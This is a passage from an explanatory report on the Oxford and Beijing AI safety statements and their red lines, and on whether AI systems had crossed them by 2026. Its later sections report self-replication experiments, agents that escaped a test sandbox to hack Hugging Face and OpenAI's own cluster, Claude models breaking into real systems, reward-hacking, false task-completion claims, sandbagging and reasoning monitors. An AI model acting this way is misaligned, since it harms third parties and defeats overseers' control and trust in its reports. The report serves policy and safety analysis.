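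Before releasing a system, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that it will not cross the red lines. A regulator could therefore stop a model without having to show that it is dangerous.

The statement says that leading developers should spend at least one third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and that governments should fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". It does not define safety research, so a company could meet part of the target by relabelling work it already does.

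Press reports got some details slightly wrong. The LessWrong post *The actual statement* sets the full text beside a *Financial Times* report that gives the share as 30 per cent, rather than the one third in both the English and Chinese texts. For a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research, the difference is $100 million. The newspaper also reported a call for an international regulatory body, but the scientists had asked for an "international coordination process", which could be as little as a regular meeting.

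The statement's most important omission is a list of red lines, since two of its five requests depend on them. A regulator adopting the statement in November 2023 could have started on registration and audits but would not have known what should trigger a shutdown. The scientists supplied a list in Beijing five months later.

### Differences between the English and Chinese texts

The organisers published the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese wording is stronger in two places. In the English version, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in the Chinese it *will* (将) pose one. The English version also says that developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross red lines, while the Chinese says they "must" prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licensing requirement.

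The Chinese text is also less exact in one place. The English text calls AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone and that nobody can be excluded from, but the Chinese text uses "common interest" (共同利益). The Chinese text of the Venice statement uses the standard economic term.

These may be accidents of hurried translation. Still, they make it hard to argue that the organisers toned down the warning for Chinese readers.

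### The eve of Bletchley

The dialogue competed for attention with government and UN initiatives on AI that fortnight. On 20 October, the last day of the dialogue, the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission posted the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023). The United Nations launched its own initiative a few days before President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, according to the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

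The summit opened two days after Biden's order. The South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese vice-minister attended and that China agreed to work with the United States, the European Union and others on managing AI risks. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Diplomats had presumably settled most of its wording before the scientists published the Oxford statement, so the statement probably did not change the declaration. At most, the statement could show ministers that experts in both countries wanted them to go further.

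### What the Chinese signatures meant

Four of the nineteen signatories worked in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing academy as a quasi-government organisation with central and municipal funding.

The Carnegie Endowment notes that prominent figures from China's AI community had joined a global statement on extinction risk earlier in 2023. Zeng had also raised the danger in a briefing to the UN Security Council, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.) At Oxford, Chinese and Western scientists went further and agreed on what governments, including their own,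 should do about the danger.

Guest and colleagues warn that American and Chinese developers might each skip safety measures because they believe the other side will not reciprocate. That belief is harder to hold if respected experts in both countries publicly say they are worried. Such statements also make it harder for people in Washington to claim that nobody in China takes these risks seriously, or for people in Beijing to dismiss the risks as a Western excuse for holding China back.

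The four signatures did not commit the Chinese government to anything. In its own initiative, the government referred to unpredictable risks and complex challenges, which are much weaker terms than existential risk, and asked countries that supply AI to respect the sovereignty of those that buy it. The best evidence that Beijing tolerated the scientists' position is that Yao and Zeng are now, according to MIRI, among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, and that Yao has continued to warn of existential risks.

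### The paper in *Science*

Six of the signatories (the four conveners, the computer scientist Dawn Song and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield) also co-wrote a longer paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). It includes many of the same requests, such as registration, the monitoring of supercomputers and at least one third of research budgets for "safety and ethical use". CHAI dates the preprint to 24 October 2023, four days after the dialogue ended. Two of its 24 authors, Geoffrey Hinton and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, joined the dialogues in Beijing. Because of this overlap, the paper cannot count as independent support for the Oxford statement.

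The preprint helps with the missing red lines by naming some capabilities that regulators should test for, such as an AI model's ability to copy itself without help, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. It also calls for companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if they find "red-line capabilities" in a model, which makes these capabilities thresholds rather than red lines.

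The journal *Science* published a revised version with 25 authors, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024. Its main addition is the argument that governments should not assume a powerful model is safe until someone proves it dangerous. Instead, the developer should have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the model may act differently in slightly different conditions or behave well because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues think that even people who doubt that AI will become very powerful can accept this requirement, since it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

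If nobody, including developers, can reliably rule out a dangerous capability, a strict regulator would have to reject every advanced model. The authors partly accept this. They want large safety margins for now and a great deal of research into better tests, and they say that governments must be ready to halt development until adequate protections exist. Russell's "full stop" at Oxford expressed the same position more briefly.

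Like the statement, the paper was well timed, coming out the day before the next AI summit, in Seoul. The University of Oxford (2024) announced the paper and criticized governments for doing too little since the Bletchley summit.

A week later, Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) reproduced the English text with a Chinese translation. In the English, regulators should require whistleblower protections, incident reporting, the registration of frontier systems and the monitoring of supercomputers. The Chinese version of that sentence includes only registration and monitoring. This could be carelessness, since the translation is loose elsewhere too, but whistleblower protection is a sensitive subject in China.

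## The Beijing dialogue and its five red lines, March 2024

The Oxford statement called for operators to shut down any AI system that crossed a red line, but did not specify any red lines. The scientists named five at the second dialogue, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on 10 and 11 March 2024.

*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists 25 signatories to the Beijing statement, while AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, counts 24. Going by the affiliations in the first list, 13 worked in China, compared with about a fifth of the signatories to the Oxford statement. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and four people from Chinese companies. Nobody from the leading American developers signed.

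The newsletter points out that Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance had not expressed major concerns about such risks before, and that signing did not commit their companies to anything. Three employees of Zhipu, now called Z.AI, have since co-written *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia staff (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### The five lines

| Red line | What the scientists ruled out | What the ban covers |
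|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Being able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems at least as capable | An ability |
| Power seeking | Taking actions "to unduly increase its power and influence" | An action |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | An effect on what people can do |
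| Cyberattacks | Being able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability |
| Deception | Being able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | An ability |

The scientists did not consider the list complete and promised to add to it at later dialogues.

A ban on an ability is much stricter than a ban on an action. For example, a model that could copy itself but never has would break the Beijing red line, but not a rule against copying. People who write about the statement often fail to keep this distinction. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote the line on replication without the words "be able to", which makes it a ban on the act. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in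 *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, write first that no system should be "able to" improve itself and later that none should be "allowed to", even though several of them work for the Safe AI Forum. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), changes the line on power seeking from a ban on the act to a ban on developing systems that "can" seek power.

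### What an inspector would have to check

An inspector can test for an ability only by getting the system to show it. To test for replication, the inspector might put a model on an isolated network with a copy of its own files and a spare computer, and ask it to get itself running on that computer. Success would show that the model has the ability, but failure would not rule it out.

The meaning of "able" is also unclear. A model may have the skill to copy itself but no opportunity to do so because of good security. If the ban covers skill alone, better security does not help the developer comply. If a model must have both skill and opportunity to cross the line, a well-secured model would be acceptable until its developer published its weights, because anyone could then run it without the security.

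The ban on cyberattacks has the same problem and two more. A security company might want a model that can find and test holes in a client's network on its own, which takes much the same skill as attacking one. The ban also covers only attacks carried out "autonomously", so it excludes those in which a criminal directs the model at each step, however much the model contributes.

The red line on deception covers only false impressions about the other four dangers, so a model that lies to customers about prices does not cross it. It is meant to protect the tests for those dangers, because an inspector who can be fooled learns little from them. This kind of deception is probably the hardest ability to test for, since a system that was very good at deceiving inspectors would pass.

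Power seeking is an action, so an inspector would look at records of what the system has done. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to run its online shop, and the agent rents ten extra servers. The inspector can see the rental in the logs, but whether it was undue depends on what the company had allowed and why the agent rented them. The inspector also finds out only afterwards, which may be too late if the agent has really gained power.

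For weapons, the inspector has to test people as well as the model. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which summarises a closed discussion among 76 experts in London, describes the usual method, an uplift study. Researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. For example, they could ask two groups of biology students to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one, and let only one group use the model. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 15 per cent succeed with it, somebody has to decide whether the increase is "substantial". The result would also differ for experts, who need less help with some steps and can make better use of help with others.

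The red line on weapons mentions only designing them, and making them may be harder. The reference to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions partly makes up for this, because both also ban production and stockpiling. The scientists included no equivalent reference for nuclear weapons.

### The exception for human approval

The ban on replication and improvement explicitly exempts a system that copies or improves itself with a human's approval and assistance. The scientists did not specify which human, so an engineer at the company could presumably give approval. A laboratory could then hand most of its research to AI without crossing the red line, as long as somebody approved the results.

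Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, accept that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants to address the problem. Under one definition that resulted, AI does most of a laboratory's research and engineering when the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They recommend that by then developers should thoroughly understand how they train their systems and test them for safety, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power.

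This helps define "approval", since people can't meaningfully approve work they don't understand. But Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company that reached one would not have to stop.

The experts in London also noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary. The Future Society reports that they worried about "rubber-stamping", where a person approves whatever the machine recommends. They raised this concern about weapons, but it applies at least as well to an engineer who has to approve hundreds of changes to a model every day.

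### The enforcement roadmap

The rest of the Beijing statement is mostly a plan for enforcing the lines. The scientists wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. This is an improvement on the Oxford statement, which mentioned only capability, because capability is harder to regulate in advance. They again gave no figure for the thresholds. Neither did the Chinese legal scholars who published a draft AI law on 16 March. According to AI Safety in China, the scholars wanted developers to register foundation models above a "certain" scale and exempted free open-source models entirely.

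Any threshold for computing power would also become outdated, because better chips and algorithms eventually let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore doubts that limits on computing power can prevent violations indefinitely. It suggests watching the most advanced models closely, so that people can prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

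The main sanction in the roadmap is exclusion from trade. Countries would adopt common rules against crossing the lines, and an international audit would check whether each country's regulations met the standard. If Brazil's regulations failed, other countries would keep out Brazilian AI products until Brazil fixed the regulations. The auditors would examine regulations rather than individual models, which is less work but depends on each country to enforce its own rules. Later that month, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, a signatory, compared global safety rules for AI with those for civil aviation. Similarly, a UN agency audits how well each country supervises aviation safety, and other countries can refuse that country's airlines.

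The scientists thought this would effectively prevent anyone from developing or deploying systems that breach the lines, which seems too optimistic. A trade sanction matters only to a company with something to sell abroad, and 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The sanction is also weakest against the United States and China, because they have large home markets and make models that other countries want. At present, many places would have little to audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that negotiators would struggle to find existing national practice on the potentially most severe harms.

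**Burden of proof.** Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. The scientists mentioned three kinds of evidence: rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. A test shows what a system did in the cases tried, a quantitative guarantee puts an upper limit on how often it will fail, and a proof rules out failure under stated assumptions. The scientists did not say which kind would be enough. At Oxford they had wanted developers to satisfy regulators, but in Beijing they wrote only that developers should demonstrate safety "convincingly" and did not say to whom.

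The scientists repeated their call for developers and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety. Later in March, HongJiang Zhang, who had signed both statements, suggested a lower minimum of 10 or 15 per cent, while noting that makers of nuclear plant equipment spend 95 per cent of theirs on safety. The newsletter reports that Ya-Qin Zhang had also asked for less than a third.

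### The meeting with Chinese officials

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers did not name or quote any of the officials.

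The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* treated the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". This is plausible, since senior Chinese officials are unlikely to meet foreigners about a proposal that their government dislikes, and the Beijing academy, which co-hosted the dialogue, depends on public funding. But the organisers say the scientists had finished the statement before they met the officials, and hearing a proposal does not commit a government to adopting it.

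Officials' later statements are the best evidence of the Chinese government's view. On 24 March, Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum, where officials meet foreign experts and executives. Wu acknowledged that AI could threaten humanity's common interests but, according to AI Safety in China, announced no new official position. The government's response looks more like tolerance, and perhaps interest, than endorsement.

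Attendees were more enthusiastic. Bengio told the Financial Times that governments around the world should impose the red lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who also signed, found "remarkable agreement" on them. The organisers chose whom to invite, however, which makes the agreement less remarkable. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that most people in China doubt that AI could rapidly improve itself, and that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from applications. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the Chinese signatories may be more worried than most of their colleagues.

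The idea of red lines did reach officials elsewhere. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, called for an international consensus on them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) takes the unofficial talks as evidence that Washington and Beijing could agree on which dangers to test for and perhaps on some red lines. It recommends that the two governments limit such discussions to the safety of commercial products and avoid national security. That would be difficult with the Beijing list, which includes weapons and cyberattacks.

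### Whether the lines are too vague to enforce

The most common objection to the Beijing lines is that nobody could enforce them as written. The scientists gave no measure for "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". A $1 million loss from a cyberattack could ruin a small company but would hardly affect a large bank. Even the line on self-improvement, which has none of these words, is unclear about minor cases. An AI system that makes its own code run slightly faster has technically improved itself, but presumably not in the way that worried the scientists.

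One interviewee at a leading developer told Field and colleagues that verifying companies' compliance would be "a nightmare". Another pointed out that a red line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. If companies had to report how far AI had automated their research, governments could decide what to do as they learned more. But reporting alone does not stop anyone, and governments may be slow to act on it.

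Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing statement, criticised it from a different direction. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, call the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" and want a theory behind them, though they accept the list as a first step. They start from how an AI disaster would unfold: something triggers a failure, the system fails, and the failure spreads. A red line can remove likely triggers, help people to respond quickly, or slow the spread. From this they derive four lines, which forbid AI to:

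- bypass effective human oversight;
- help anyone to act against large numbers of people without their consent;
- change the operating rules of infrastructure without authorisation;
- independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

The scheme from Zeng and colleagues covers the five Beijing lines and adds mass surveillance and manipulation, but it is no more precise than the Beijing text. They admit that "critical decisions", over which people must keep control, still needs a definition. Another of the scheme's phrases, "technologies that do not benefit humanity", is vaguer than anything in the Beijing text.

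Defenders of the lines can reply that the scientists never presented them as finished law. The roadmap called for ways to make the lines testable before systems had a meaningful chance of crossing them. That was a fair answer in March 2024, but it gets weaker every year. More than a year later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still treated translating such goals into technical rules as an open problem.

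They can also point out that treaties often contain vague terms. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification, without specifying the quantities. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A vague rule can establish that something is wrong, but it does little to help catch a government that cheats. Several of the experts in London still wanted to base a ban on AI-assisted weapons on the existing treaties, because nearly every country has already accepted them.

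More practically, regulators can make a vague line clearer by working through cases. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends agreeing first on what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them. For the hard case of power seeking, it suggests forbidding any action that leaves a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This doesn't help much, because it replaces one vague word, "unduly", with another, "substantially", and it might cover an agent that downloads a useful manual. The essay's other suggestion, listing specific cases, is more promising. Regulators could decide, for example, that an agent must not open a bank account or give itself new passwords.

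The World Economic Forum's March 2025 article, which Russell co-wrote, similarly improves on the Beijing statement by choosing acts that an observer can recognise. The Beijing statement forbids autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, so an inspector has to estimate the damage. The article instead forbids breaking into computer systems without authorisation, and an inspector can usually tell whether that has happened. It keeps the ban on self-copying but has no line on self-improvement or power seeking. The article links to cases where AI systems had already crossed some of its lines, or could in tests. It also says that a useful line should be hard to comply with, so that a company has to design a safer system rather than simply filter a model's answers.

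These changes make the lines easier to enforce but leave out some of what the scientists feared most. The Forum's list does not cover automated AI research, which 20 of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study considered one of the most severe and urgent risks. Another approach is to keep the broad lines and add earlier warnings. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adopts all five Beijing lines and adds a "yellow line", a lower level of capability at which stricter testing begins. If developers have to slow down well before a red line, its exact position matters less.

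Placing the burden of proof on developers also makes vague red lines less of a problem for regulators, since developers who are unsure where a line is have a reason to stay well away from it. But they still have to prove that their systems will do so, and the OECD essay concludes that for many current language models they "probably" cannot. As with the proposal in *Science*, a strict regulator would then have to keep many of today's models off the market, including some from companies whose executives signed the Beijing statement.

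## Whether AI systems have since crossed the Beijing lines

By late 2026, AI systems had crossed the Beijing lines on self-copying, power seeking and cyberattacks, at least on a natural reading of the text, and had partly crossed the line on weapons. The lines on self-improvement and deception are worded too loosely for anyone to decide whether AI systems have crossed them.

### Copying itself

In December 2024, nine months after the statement, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two models had crossed this line. They connected an open-weight model from Meta and another from Alibaba to software that let the models run commands on a computer. They told each model to replicate itself and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the whole system was running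 at the end. Neither model refused in any trial. Meta's succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

Those models have since been superseded, but the same team soon repeated the test on more systems. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems ten times each and found that 11 could copy themselves, two of them in 70 per cent of trials. One model that succeeded in three trials was small enough to run on a decent home computer. The copy now had to run in a separate container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like another machine. The researchers also left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the model had to identify what was missing.

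The main objection is that the test was easy. The researchers supplied the login for the second container, and the model's own files were in a folder it could read. Also, anyone could already download these models, so an extra copy did little harm in itself.

Another objection is that the line forbids a system to be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and in these trials a human had asked for the copy and provided the password. On a strict reading, no experiment that begins with an instruction can show a breach. That reading seems too strict, because a model that can do the whole job when a researcher asks can also do it for a criminal, or as a step in another task. Pan and colleagues saw a few cases of the second kind, in which a system working on something else came across a plan to shut it down and copied itself first, though they had designed the scenario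 to make this likely.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits replication into four abilities: getting hold of a model's weights (its parameters), installing them on a new computer, acquiring money or computing power, and staying on the new computer without anyone regaining control. On 15 of its 20 families of tasks, the best of seven leading models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine families. None of the seven models could pass the kind of identity check that banks use.

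AISI reported in December 2025 that the best success rate on 11 of those families had risen from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself, because RepliBench tests each step separately and a model may be unable to string the steps together. The benchmark is better at ruling replication out, since a model that cannot do a necessary step cannot copy itself.

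*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence and dealt with the main objection to the Fudan experiments by giving the models no password. A model had to break into the second machine before it could copy anything onto it. The results below leave out trials in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its trials.

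| Model | What it copied | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | An Alibaba model | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | An Alibaba model | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | An Alibaba model | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | An Alibaba model | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from Alibaba | Itself | 16 of 48 |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers gave them another model to copy. The IDAIS text also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". If installing a model counts as creating one, Opus 4.6 may not have crossed the line in any of its 29 successes, because the Alibaba model it installed is much worse than Opus 4.6 at this task. Opus 4 may have crossed it twice, because the same model is better at the task than Opus 4.

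Qwen3.6-27B is the clearer case. In one run it copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, and the copies went on to Finland and India, all in under three hours and with no human intervention after the first instruction. The targets were deliberately weak, with one easy flaw each and none of the defences a company would normally have. Air and colleagues also point out that few servers on the internet are both easy to break into and powerful enough to run such a model. But this model still crossed the Beijing line, which forbids the ability and sets no minimum for the other machine's defences.

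*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) gives another reason not to be too reassured by low success rates. On an isolated test network, individual attempts to spread often failed, but the worm kept spreading because every existing copy could try again.

It is much less clear that models would copy themselves unasked. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told 21 versions of various models to keep an online service running while another program kept shutting parts of it down. The instructions did not mention copying. Eighteen launched new instances of the service in some trials, and seven at least once set up a separate instance that the program could not reach. Engineers routinely start extra instances of a service, so this is weak evidence of self-preservation. For models that run on a developer's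 servers, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) also counts a copy of the surrounding software as replication, although the developer could cut off every such copy at once.

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using these abilities than about AI acting alone. Developers seem less worried about replication than they used to be. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has removed it from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to delay a release.

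### Improving itself

The same Beijing line forbids self-improvement without human approval and assistance, but there is much less evidence that AI systems have crossed this part of it. AI systems already help to train other AI systems, as the experts in London noted. MIRI quotes a passage in which TC260, China's main standards body for AI, describes a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. Whether this crosses the line depends on how much of the process people still approve.

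At OpenAI, people still decide whether large training runs go ahead. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models after a security incident that summer. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff looked for evidence that the models would behave well.

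But a developer can approve a training run without knowing what the model will learn in it. OpenAI reviewed a run that had helped produce the model behind the incident. Somebody had presumably approved the run, but OpenAI found that it had rewarded elaborate cheating, which nobody had approved and which became more common as training went on.

AI agents already make smaller changes to themselves without approval. Liu and colleagues let agents running on four open-weight models use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents could rewrite the file that held their basic instructions, and the stronger models did so more. The researchers then gave all four models a file that one agent had rewritten and tried 30 attacks on each model. Against the most vulnerable model, 16 attacks succeeded with its original file and ten with the new one. Slightly fewer attacks also succeeded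 against the other three.

On a literal reading, an AI system had improved itself without anyone approving the change. The agents may simply have picked up good habits from the forum, where about a third of the most popular posts were about safety. Self-modification can also make systems less safe. When Liu and colleagues let 11 models build and keep their own tools, every model later reused unsafe tools in sensitive tasks, in 24 to 56 per cent of tests.

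None of this shows an AI system building a more capable successor without people, which is presumably what the line is meant to prevent. The line's wording does not distinguish between that and rewriting a text file, so it is impossible to tell whether the line has been crossed.

### Power seeking

The best evidence here comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone on a separate task, without internet access. Instead, the agents set up a shared message board, got online, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had full administrator control of one of its research clusters. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, and OpenAI says no human directed it.

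The agents seem to have simply been looking for answers to copy. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* similarly describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended.

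Some agents went further and stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. AI safety researchers have long predicted something like this. More access helps with almost any goal, so a system may accumulate it without valuing it for its own sake. Other agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

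The Beijing line forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power, whatever the motive. "Unduly" is vague, but taking over another company's servers to cheat on a test clearly crossed the line.

Some cases are harder to judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with the shrinking online service, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran more than three instances of the service in 80 per cent of trials and rarely achieved its goal. It took far more computing power than it needed, but this could just be bad engineering.

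### Help with weapons

AISI compared two groups of people without scientific training who tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. AISI scores such protocols on a ten-point scale and has checked some in a laboratory.

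Whether that is a "substantial" increase, as the Beijing line requires, depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 10 per cent do, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 34 per cent. If 1 per cent do, it raises the rate to less than 5 per cent.

Turning a written protocol into a weapon also takes practical skill, and AI seems to help with that. AISI found that every leading model it tested gave better advice than human experts on troubleshooting experiments, and that novices using AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. In late 2025, though, the models still could not complete one of AISI's biological design tasks from start to finish.

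Developers use safeguards to keep this help from people who would misuse it. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but this is getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards on open-weight models offer much less protection, because users can remove them.

This line has been partly crossed. In biology, AI clearly improves what beginners can plan and probably improves what they can do. There is less evidence on chemistry and none on nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that a beginner with AI could design a working weapon of mass destruction.

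### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers or their data.

OpenAI disclosed its part in this on 21 July, and Anthropic then went through 141,006 of its own test runs. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner they were online. The three models behaved differently:

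- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further in.
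- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. That seems fair for the research model but less so for Opus 4.7. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but not for the Beijing line, which depends only on whether a system can carry out such attacks autonomously. In both companies' cases, people had given the models a hacking task but had not chosen these victims.

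The line also requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the disclosed damage to outsiders probably falls short of that. Neither company has estimated the damage, but the victims seem to have lost some data, some credentials and a good deal of staff time. OpenAI's own losses may be larger. It says its response delayed frontier research at significant cost, but the Beijing statement does not specify whether a developer's losses from its own experiment count.

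If the line bans the ability to cause serious losses, though, a system can cross it without causing any. An intruder with administrator control of a company's servers could delete its data or shut down its service. On that reading, AI systems have crossed this line too.

Other tests gave similar results. AISI found in late 2025 that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with under 9 per cent two years earlier, but still struggled with long simulated attacks. In 2026, according to AISI, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. AISI rates the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. GLM comes from Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement.

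### Deception

Plenty of evidence shows that models sometimes mislead the people testing them. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to conceal what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). While running RepliBench, AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started. Others quietly skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Such behavior can make a model look less capable than it is, even when the model is not lying.

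Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's work by the law firm CMS, says that models can do this when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they do it spontaneously. Liu and colleagues found that flawed examples making up 1 to 5 per cent of the training data were enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects.

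The Beijing line is harder to cross because it covers only systems that can "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about the other four dangers. OpenAI did misunderstand its agents for a while. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in July did not know how significant this was.

The agents had not needed to fool anyone, however, because OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour. When OpenAI later tried its current system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents whose own notes give them away are not deceiving anyone consistently. (At Anthropic, the misunderstanding ran the other way, since the designers had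 misinformed the models.)

Nobody has published evidence that an AI system has crossed the red line on deception, but this is only weak evidence that none has, because a system that was good enough at deception would pass the tests.

### Which lines can be tested

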